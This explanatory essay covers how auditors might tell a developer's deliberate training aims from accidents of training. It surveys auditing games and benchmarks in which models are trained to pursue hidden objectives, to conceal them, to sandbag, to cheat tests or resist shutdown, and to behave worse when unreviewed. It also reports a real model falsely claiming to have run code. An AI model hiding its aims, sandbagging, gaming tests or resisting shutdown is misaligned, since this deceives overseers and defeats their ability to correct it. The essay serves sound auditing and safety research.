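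The method requires more information than auditors usually have. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the method takes as known, including the set of rewards the designer could have chosen. A company's records of rejected options could supply part of that set. The method also assumes that designers make simple, independent errors, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they want to allow for systematic ones. The method's central assumption would be false if a developer wrote a respectable-looking reward to hide its real purpose.

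### Bad aims or bad judgement?

The constant c in inverse reward design stands for competence, and the auditor has to assume a value for it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this value can't be inferred from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward R, which represents her aims, and a planner p, which turns those aims into behaviour and includes her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

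Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because some planner (a rule that turns a reward into behaviour) produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more situations does not help, since a planner can produce the behaviour seen in those situations too.

Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior is not enough to recover their aims. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable language for measuring simplicity. They also argue, without a proof, that sensible accounts of human aims and biases are more complicated. Reversing both the aims and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether somebody wanted a result or its opposite.

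Suppose a company releases a chatbot that flatters users and harms some of them. Each of these descriptions fits that behaviour.

| What the company wanted | How it made decisions |
|---|---|
| To keep users, with flattery as a means | It chose rewards that served its aims |
| To give honest advice | It misjudged rewards in a way that produced flattery |
| Nothing in particular | It followed a fixed routine |
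| To drive users away | It always chose the worst option for its aims |

The theorem does not show that these descriptions are equally plausible, and the company cannot use it as a defence. If it ruled out conclusions about a developer's intent, it would also rule out conclusions about anyone else's. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge one another's aims and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone.

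The result also applies to internal documents, because writing an email is behaviour too. In principle, someone could claim that Volkswagen's engineers wanted clean cars, and that they stored official test patterns in the engine software and warned one another about cheating only because they were confused. People reject this explanation because they assume that confused engineers would rarely make such well-coordinated mistakes, and that engineers usually mean what they write to colleagues.

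An assumption about a company's competence can make it possible to infer its aim, but the answer may depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 per cent chance that the company wanted flattery, and thinks such a company would produce a flattering chatbot 90 per cent of the time. If companies that don't want flattery release a flattering chatbot only 2 per cent of the time, the chance that this one wanted it rises to 83 per cent. If they release one half the time, the chance rises to only 17 per cent.

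An auditor can estimate a developer's competence from cases where its aims are not in dispute. No developer wants its chatbot to repeat the same sentence forever, for example, so the time it takes to fix such faults is evidence of its skill. The auditor must assume that this skill carries over to fixing flattery, which is harder to notice and may be good for business.

Alternatively, the auditor can make assumptions about aims. Few companies probably want to hurt users for its own sake, and many probably want to keep them. This excludes some of the stranger descriptions, but it doesn't separate a company that used flattery to retain people from one that wanted honest advice and chose a poor reward. To tell these apart, the auditor could look for the team's private predictions, made before training began, about what the reward would do, and assume they were sincere.

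## How often do audits find an aim that was deliberately trained into a model?

Auditors can seldom check whether they have correctly inferred what a real company wanted from its model. To measure how often audits succeed, researchers use models whose aim they chose themselves. A "red team" trains the aim into a model and keeps its methods secret. One or more "blue teams" then investigate the model and submit reports, which the red team grades against what it did.

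### Chocolate in the omelette

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game with four blue teams. Researchers at the company, which makes the Claude models, invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, in three ways:

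1. They trained it on computer-written documents stating that reward models really do make these 52 errors.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors in its answers.
3. They trained it not to disclose why it behaved this way.

The finished model also exploited errors that the second kind of training had left out. The only link between the 52 behaviours was the documents' statement that reward models favour them. The researchers concluded that the model had learned which behaviours reward models score highly and had acquired a general tendency to produce them.

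The blue teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After the blue teams had explored freely for a while, the red team told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason.

Three of the four teams identified both the cause and the list of errors by finding the small set of training documents about reward models. They could then read the errors off the documents or question the model about reward models. The fourth team, which failed, had no access to the training data.

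The best team found the documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into components that each tend to respond to one subject. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which components responded. One of them also responded strongly to the documents about reward models.

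That result was less impressive than it first seemed, because an ordinary search of the training data for texts with a similar meaning found the same documents equally well. The autoencoder had an advantage when the researchers started from the odd behaviour. Searching the data for the chocolate omelette only found more recipes, but autoencoder components related to reward models' errors were active while the model wrote the recipe. The researchers switched those components on and off and confirmed that the components helped cause the model to add chocolate.

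The documents amounted to a written specification of the 52 behaviours, and a real developer may never have written one. Anthropic warns that a small part of the training data may not explain a real model's faults, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the results of four teams.

### The same model without its training data

Later experiments tested what auditors could find without the documents, using the same model or a copy of it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe its activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

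Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with this tool found the model's underlying motivation between 12 and 15 per cent of the time. Without it, the auditor succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for inspecting activations. The tool's descriptions are sometimes false and can mention phrases that the model never received, so the researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

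In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a single add-on to make each one describe its own. They attached the add-on to a replica of Anthropic's model and asked it 100 general questions. The replica disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the add-on. It never disclosed that it was pursuing high scores from reward models, so an auditor would have learned about some of the behaviours but not the aim that caused them.

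### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead had an AI agent investigate 56 models, each a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered every user, for example, while others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions or gave Anthropic employees only positive feedback.

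The researchers used two methods to train each behaviour into a model. One used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then used two further methods to train the models not to disclose the behaviour. One of these worked better because it explicitly penalised disclosures.

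The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
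| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the model continues a response that somebody else has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: altering activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best conditions, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three tools did no better than chat alone. The investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

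Good evidence did not always lead to the right guess either. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering was harmful because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

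### Why documents gave the behaviour away

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3 per cent for models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against revealing their aim. It was 22.2 per cent for models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger training, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models.

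A model trained on documents has learned to produce text that describes its behaviour. An auditor may therefore get something close to a description by having the model continue a suitable piece of raw text. This method, text completion, succeeded on more than 80 per cent of these models. A model trained on conversations has learned to act in a certain way without reading any description of it, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that such models disclosed their behaviour less readily when asked.

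The lower figure is probably the better guide to a commercial model. A developer that wanted a chatbot to flatter would have little reason to train it on thousands of documents saying that it flatters. The developer would more likely train it on examples of flattery or reward it for flattering. None of the models in AuditBench learned their behaviour from a reward model's scores.

Artificial training could also make success rates on test models higher or lower than they would be on real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour instilled by short, narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely. But narrow training can also hide evidence by damaging a model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 test models from another collection with a tool that converts intermediate activations into words. The tool recovered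 hidden behaviours better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

### False accusations

All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the investigator worked from the premise that there was one to find. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often the investigator would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none. Allowing ten guesses is also generous. If nine of ten accusations against a real company were wrong, a regulator would have no obvious way to tell which one was right.

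Shenoy and colleagues report that their add-on succeeded 59 per cent of the time on AuditBench, about the same as text completion in the benchmark's own results. But when they attached it to models without the behaviours it had learned to report, it tended to report them anyway.

They also tested the add-on on two models from a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on certain tests. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the game's blue team had examined two sandbagging models and three innocent ones, and had classified only one of the five correctly. With the add-on, the two sandbagging models reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of their responses, compared with 15.8 per cent for AuditBench models that did not sandbag. A single report of sandbagging would therefore only about double the odds that a model was doing it.

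An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can use a more focused test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly trained models on blatant examples of the behaviour, changing only a small, random share of the adjustable weights. A model that already had the behaviour in hidden form should learn it more easily than one that did not.

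Kane and colleagues made five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting techniques could not distinguish these from five well-behaved models, but briefly training the models revealed the difference in every pair. Brief training also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were made from, using examples related to the hidden behaviour but not identical to it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and the auditor must already have thought of a behaviour to test for it.

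### Comparing a model before and after training

If a developer provides the versions from before and after a training step, an auditor can look for whatever changed. Researchers call this model diffing. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated it as follows:

1. Sort a large set of prompts into groups by subject, and have both versions answer all of them.
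2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group, and ask it to describe how the two versions differ.
3. Give another language model that description and a single answer to a new prompt, without revealing which version wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one version rather than the other.
4. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two versions better than chance. The threshold is set so that no more than about 5 per cent of the surviving descriptions should be flukes.
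5. Summarise the surviving descriptions as a short list of themes.

The third step matters because a language model asked to find a difference will nearly always report one. A description's score was the chance that it correctly ranked a random answer from one version against a random answer from the other, so guessing would score 0.5.

To test the procedure, they instructed one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personalities and compared it with a copy without those instructions. In every run, at least one surviving description identified the personality, even though the prompts concerned other traits. On average, 65 per cent of the groups of prompts produced such a description. Rankings of answers based on these descriptions were correct 96 per cent of the time within the group that had produced them, and 92 per cent of the time in other groups.

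The researchers then examined three real changes to models.

| Change | Prompts about personality and values: descriptions that survived | Sentence-completion prompts: descriptions that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the reasoning of a stronger model | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 |
| Editing ten facts directly in the weights | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 |
| Training a model to forget Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 |

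The model trained to forget Harry Potter had become vaguer and less accurate when it completed sentences, but the effect was weak. For the surviving descriptions, the average chance of a correct ranking was only 0.59. The procedure found no differences on the personality prompts, which suggests that it does not produce false differences.

The edited model is the most relevant to intent. Pope and colleagues changed ten facts in it, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change, but the model often drifted from unrelated questions to the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it was more willing to justify harm or deception. These were side effects of edits meant to change individual facts, though an outsider who saw the model bring up Albania might well suspect a political motive.

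The procedure can only find differences that its prompts bring out. If a model recommended one supplier only to hospital purchasing departments, the comparison would miss it unless some prompts came from hospital buyers or resembled theirs. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may miss rare behaviour.

Kocher and colleagues avoid some of this dependence on prompts by examining the scores a model gives to every possible next token, including those it would almost never choose. They run the model from before and after training on ordinary web text and count which tokens training most often made more likely. For instance, a model trained on false claims about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. A single pass on models with deliberately implanted biases found words related to more than a third of the biases.

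The same comparison also picks up incidental formatting. In a model trained on false claims about baking and computer code, one group of boosted tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters. These fragments came from the headings of the training documents and did not reflect what the researchers wanted the model to learn.

Simple tools can work as well as more elaborate ones for finding differences between models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved version of a simple method, in which a language model describes the differences, performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

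### Guessing the training data from the weights

The training documents decided the outcome of Anthropic's auditing game, so an auditor could use a way to reconstruct them from the model. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) partly achieves this for fine-tuning data. The method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and a large collection of public text to choose from.

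If g(x) is the direction in which training on text x would move the weights, the method looks for a set of texts B that makes

Σ g(x) · (θ_f − θ₀), added up over every x in B,

as large as possible. In other words, it looks for texts that would together have pushed the original model towards the finished one. It adds texts one at a time, because trying every combination would take far too long.

The researchers fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2 medium, to sort texts into categories. They then selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages, labeled them with this model, and trained a new model on the labeled passages.

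| Data used to train the new model | News topics (4 categories) | Encyclopedia entries (14 categories) | Film reviews (2 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 66% | 40% | 55% |
| Passages the method selected | 80% | 60% | 64% |
| The true training data | 88% | 88% | 81% |

A set of texts can have much the same effect on a model as the real training data while hardly resembling it. The selected passages were useful substitutes, but on a measure of how far two sets of text differ in meaning, they were 1.07 from the true news data, while random passages were 1.11 away. Replacing all the selected passages with true examples would have reduced the distance to about 0.69.

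For an auditor, this is the same difficulty as recovering a reward from behaviour, where many rewards fit the same behaviour. The method did better when the public collection contained some of the real training data, so it could help confirm a suspicion that a developer used a particular published dataset. But a public collection is unlikely to contain the developer's own instructions to writers or raters.

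### Would the same tools flag an accident?

Some behaviours may be impossible to find with any of these methods. Audits that examined only models' outputs have often failed to detect training to favour a particular person or organisation only in narrow circumstances. In theory, cryptographic techniques could also hide some behaviours from any efficient inspection of a finished model.

Even a perfect score in these games would not show that auditors can tell whether a behaviour was intended. The researchers had planted the behaviours themselves, so they did not ask auditors to judge whether they were deliberate. The sandbagging game included some models that were not sandbagging, but auditors had to decide only whether a model was sandbagging, not whether anyone had intended it to.

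In Anthropic's game, the red team deliberately trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models. Ordinary reinforcement learning also pushes a model towards high scores, so a company that wanted honest answers could end up with a similar model by accident. A blue team that correctly identified the model's aim would still not know whether the developer had intended it.

The tools also respond to unplanned behaviour. Kane and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model that sometimes falsely states that it has run code. When they allowed only 5 per cent of the adjustable weights to change, training produced 64 per cent of the effect of full training for false statements about running code, and none of it for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs. The method gives the same kind of results for a planted behaviour, but there is no evidence that Qwen's developers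 wanted their model to lie about running code.

During testing of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. In one case, their tool's descriptions of the activations kept referring to a user whose first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but whose answers had not. On their own, the descriptions could suggest that somebody had trained the model to identify Russian speakers.

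## What do the training data, rewards and logs add?

Anthropic's researchers found the cause of Claude's Russian answers in its training data, which outsiders rarely get to see. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of how it traced a model's habit through its own records, although the habit was silly.

### Goblins at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. After users complained in November 2025 that the new model was oddly overfamiliar, the company checked the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Nobody found this especially alarming,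 because a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

The creatures were much more noticeable in GPT-5.4. Staff sorted ChatGPT's traffic by the personality users had selected and found that "Nerdy" produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. The published part of the Nerdy system prompt contains instructions to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness, but no mention of creatures.

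The prompt could explain some of the whimsy, but the growth from one model to the next suggested that training also played a part. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. Keeping the task the same matters because a request for a fairy tale can produce goblins whatever the reward. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined.

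That percentage does not show how large the advantage was. The comparison also can't isolate the word's effect on the score, because an answer that contains "goblin" may be more playful in other ways too. A more direct test would be to replace "goblin" with a duller word and score the answer again.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. If the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1 to 4 per cent with the prompt, for example, it might rise from 0.01 to 0.04 per cent without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's answers without the prompt.

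Reusing the models' outputs could then strengthen the habit. Developers often fine-tune models on model-written responses, so a phrase that earns reward at one stage can become a training example at the next. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further searching found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

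OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Goblins appeared more often in its output than in GPT-5.4's, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with a Nerdy personality. The company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress mentions of goblins.

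### Cause without intent

Four kinds of record made this explanation possible.

| Record | What it showed | What OpenAI could not have known without it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT traffic, labelled by personality | A small share of responses contained most of the goblins | Which part of training to examine |
| Training outputs, with scores from separate rewards | The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Which reward was responsible, since a single total would have mixed them together |
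| Mention rates during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt | The habit grew in both conditions | Whether the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy prompt |
| Fine-tuning data for the next model | Many examples contained creature words | How the habit could outlast the personality |

These records don't show what anybody wanted. The evidence about intention is the reward's purpose, which was to encourage a nerdy style, and OpenAI's statement that it had favoured creatures "unknowingly". The team would presumably have used the same reward if it had produced no goblins, so the goblins were a side effect by the counterfactual test. OpenAI decided to remove the reward signal, which is consistent with this.

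The company does not explain why the reward favoured creatures. If a reward model scored outputs for playfulness, its training examples may explain the preference.

The account also comes from OpenAI, the company whose intentions are in question. We have little reason to doubt it here, because OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from the goblin habit. If the habit had been recommending OpenAI's own paid products, an auditor could still have traced it to a reward using the same four records, but would want proof that the records were genuine and much better evidence that the people who designed the reward had not expected the result.

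### Turning preferences into principles

OpenAI's staff knew which words to look for. Preference data is harder to search because each record contains two responses and a choice between them, but no reason for it.

In constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction. They start with the judgements and look for the constitution c that maximises

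agreement(original choices, choices a language model makes using c),

with no more than n principles in c. Their method has four main stages:

1. Show a language model a pair of responses and the rater's choice, and ask for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Repeat this for many pairs.
2. Group similar principles together and keep one from each group.
3. Have a language model apply each principle to every pair, either voting for one of the responses or marking the principle as irrelevant.
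4. Discard principles that do not help to reproduce the choices, or that are relevant to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs. Rank the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keep the top n.

To test the method, the researchers made three sets of 30 pairs from principles they had chosen. In the first set, the choices favoured cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. In the second, they favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those choices. The inferred principles helped GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduce the choices in the first and third sets. They made little difference in the second, where the model would have made most of the choices anyway. The inferred principles often closely matched the original ones, but pairs written to illustrate a single clear rule are much easier to explain than real ratings.

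Findeis and colleagues also used AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. They inferred principles from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. When they reversed all the human choices, GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of them without any principles and 66 per cent with the inferred ones. With 324 pairs for inference and 324 for testing, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent. On the original choices, the principles did not improve GPT-4o's agreement, because its choices already mostly matched the raters'. An auditor who reports a high score for a constitution therefore also needs to report the same model's score without one.

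### The same principles, different decisions

Two of the method's inventors contributed to a critique of it, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir et al., June 2026). The paper argues that a list of principles is not yet a rule for making decisions.

Suppose a constitution favours accurate, short and polite answers, and accuracy best predicts which answers raters choose. A rater compares an accurate answer that is long and impolite with a wrong one that is short and polite. If each principle counts equally, the wrong answer wins by two to one. If the most predictive principle takes priority, the accurate answer wins. A developer who puts accuracy first and one who would trade it for brevity and politeness could both have written this constitution.

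The researchers measured how much this matters on three preference datasets, using six language models. They applied the same principles in two ways, with a language model as judge and by simple majority vote. The two methods made the same choice 73.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement rose to 78.4 per cent after the researchers discarded weak principles early and rewrote borderline ones using examples where those principles had failed.

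| How the principles were applied | Match with raters, original principles | Match with raters, improved principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most reliable relevant principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |

Even the best combination failed to reproduce about a third of the raters' choices. The language model's advantage with the original principles may also come partly from its own preferences. Clifford and colleagues point out that a judge given a vague list can fill the gaps with unwritten criteria.

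Language models also disagreed about what individual principles meant. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they favoured the same response about 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent when a single model was asked twice. Different models and procedures produced substantially different lists of principles that reproduced the data about equally well. Recovering a reward from behaviour has the same problem, but here the competing answers are in plain English, which makes it easier to mistake one of them for the truth.

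### Whose values are in the data?

An auditor might find that "prefer warm, supportive answers" and "prefer answers that agree with the user" explain a developer's preference data equally well. In a lawsuit, each side would choose the principle that helped its case. The auditor would be safer using several models and several ways of combining principles, and relying only on the principles that keep appearing.

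A slight bias may not show up. If raters choose a flattering answer over a plain one 55 per cent of the time, they will choose it in about 36 of 65 relevant pairs. Unbiased raters would choose it in 36 or more nearly a quarter of the time. The auditor would need about 400 relevant pairs for 55 per cent to be two standard errors above an even split. Yet a preference this small can be enough to make a model flatter people constantly.

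Principles that survive these checks still describe the raters. The developer influenced the ratings by choosing and instructing the raters, and by deciding which of their judgements to keep. If its guidelines asked for frank answers but the ratings favour flattery, the raters departed from the guidelines, and it matters whether anyone at the developer noticed. If the guidelines told raters to reward agreement with the user, the guidelines are much better evidence of the developer's intention than any principles reconstructed from the ratings, which would only confirm that the raters had complied.

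### Could the developer have seen it coming?

Blame for a side effect depends partly on whether it could have been foreseen, even if nobody intended it, so an auditor may need to know whether anyone could have predicted it from the training data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues built 6,575 datasets to study this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). Each dataset has about 150 prompts and responses and makes a model trained on it more likely to behave in one of eight ways, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if it lived in the nineteenth century. One dataset contains everyday questions with nothing distressing in them, but a model trained on it apologized repeatedly when criticized.

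The researchers asked people who work in machine learning to read samples from 64 of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. In 63 per cent of trials, the 21 participants who passed an attention check chose a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Random guessing would have been right in 50 per cent of trials, because many of the datasets cause more than one of the behaviours.

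OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 per cent of the time. But 67 per cent of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer would have done slightly better than the human experts. A stricter score counts only the behaviour that the dataset was built to cause. On that score, the experts were right in 21 per cent of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 57 per cent, while guessing would be right in 12.5 per cent.

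In a real case, Ye and colleagues report that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest, which was discovered after the model's release. The experts' results suggest that a developer could read such data carefully and still not expect this outcome. But GPT-5.6 Sol's results will weaken the argument that no reasonable check would have revealed the risk.

However, a developer may have intended a behaviour even if the training data looks ordinary. Ye and colleagues found their datasets by having programs search for text that would cause a chosen behaviour, look like ordinary training data and surprise a reader. A developer could run the same kind of search to hide its intent. The resulting dataset might be indistinguishable from one that caused the behaviour by accident, but the logs would show that the developer had searched for it.

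### Predicting the effect without training

Another approach uses a model's internal activations to predict what a dataset will do to it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run the untrained model on the dataset and record its activations at the end of each example. They average these to get a summary h for each layer of the model. They then ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, while replacing its activations a with

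a + αh,

where α sets the strength of the effect. If the model now mentions pandas more often, the method predicts that training on the data will make it favour pandas.

They tried this on data that people and language models had screened to remove any visible link to the thing it promoted. Keyword searches and a check by GPT-4o found nothing suspicious. The figures below show how often the model Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

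| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Only the predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close, although Wang and colleagues call the method reliable. A developer relying on the Reagan prediction would have expected a mild preference but ended up with an obsession. For New York City, even the predicted direction was wrong.

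The figures also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers tried strengths of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer predicting in advance would not know which strength was best, and the choice greatly affects the prediction. In one test with the Reagan data, predictions were between about 18 and 21 per cent with α at 2, and between 0 and 12 per cent with α at 3, where the model began to produce nonsense. The method takes roughly a fifth of the computing time of training, so it could be a quick first check, but a developer would still have to think of asking about a specific topic, such as pandas.

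Training on ordinary data also nearly eliminated Qwen's preference for New York City, so the biased data may not have caused the drop. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured this kind of drift by training models on data designed to encourage no particular trait. In one model, traits still shifted about half as much as they typically did when training targeted a different trait. An auditor therefore needs to compare the results with those of a run on neutral data before attributing a modest change in behaviour to a dataset.

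### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that shows no sign of it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. Tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
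2. Throw away any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune another copy, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before. The teacher's preference for cats seems to change some of the digits it produces, and adjusting the student's weights to match those digits can also give the student that preference. Other researchers found that the effect disappears if training skips the places where the teacher and student would have predicted different digits.

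The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it in some open-weight models when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It weakened if the added set was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one case, a student model's mentions of wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. Cloud and colleagues got more consistent results with OpenAI's models, but they trained those through a service whose methods are not public, so nobody outside the company can say why.

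Some apparent cases of subliminal learning may be ordinary drift. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences for particular animals rose and fell during training even when the teacher model had no favourite. The strongest initial preferences moved the most.

Where the effect is real, an auditor could read every list of numbers in the dataset without finding any sign of a preference for cats. Records of where the data came from are more useful, including which model wrote it and what instructions that model had. An instruction to love cats would be about the most direct evidence of intention possible. But if the teacher model had acquired its preference by accident, its numbers could look much the same, and a developer who trained a new model on them would pass the trait on without knowing it existed.

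### From an output back to its training examples

When there is no telltale word to search for, researchers can try to calculate how much each training example contributed to an output. This is called data attribution. If g(x) is again the direction in which training on a text x would move the weights, a small training step of size η on x changes the logarithm of the probability of some output y by about

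η g(y) · g(x).

If the result is 0.01, the step makes y about 1 per cent more likely. If it is negative, the step makes y less likely. To estimate the total contribution of x, an investigator adds up the results for every step that used it. Because g changes as the model learns, the investigator needs versions of the model that the developer saved during training.

Influence functions estimate how a model would differ if training had given one example slightly more weight. They require only the finished model and its training data. Roger Grosse and colleagues used them to study large language models in 2023. In 2022, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed a more experimental method, in which they trained many models on different subsets of the data and learned to predict a model's output based on which examples it was trained on. Training that many large language models would take far too much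 computation.

The same mathematics can help people plant an influence. In one search, Ye and colleagues trained a program to write examples and rewarded it according to how much a single training step on each example would favour the target behaviour over a neutral answer.

Attribution works best when a few examples have a large effect. If a habit comes from 50,000 slightly flattering answers, a list of the ten most influential will make it look as though those ten caused it. If two batches of data would each produce the habit alone, removing just one leaves the habit in place, and an investigator who tests them separately could wrongly rule out both. The best way to confirm a cause is to retrain the model without the suspected data. Even that can mislead, because Ye and colleagues found that some of their datasets did not produce the same side effect when they repeated the training.

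Outsiders can try these methods only on models whose training data is public. Most open-weight developers release the weights but not the data. A few groups publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, releases its OLMo models with their training data, code and intermediate versions. In 2025 the institute released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match parts of a model's answer word for word. The model could have learned the wording from a matching passage, but the match does not prove that it did. The tool is also little help with a habit such as flattery, which a model can express in words that appear nowhere in its training data.

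With a fully open model, an outsider can do much of what OpenAI's staff did with the goblins, and can sometimes answer questions that the weights alone can't. If such a model knew almost nothing about a certain pesticide, the filtering code would show whether its developers had removed text about it, and a comment in the code might explain why. But published files seldom include the discussions in which people chose one filter or reward over another. Findings about an open model also reveal little about a closed one, whose developer used different data and may have wanted something else.

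## How can deliberate behaviour be told from an accident of training?

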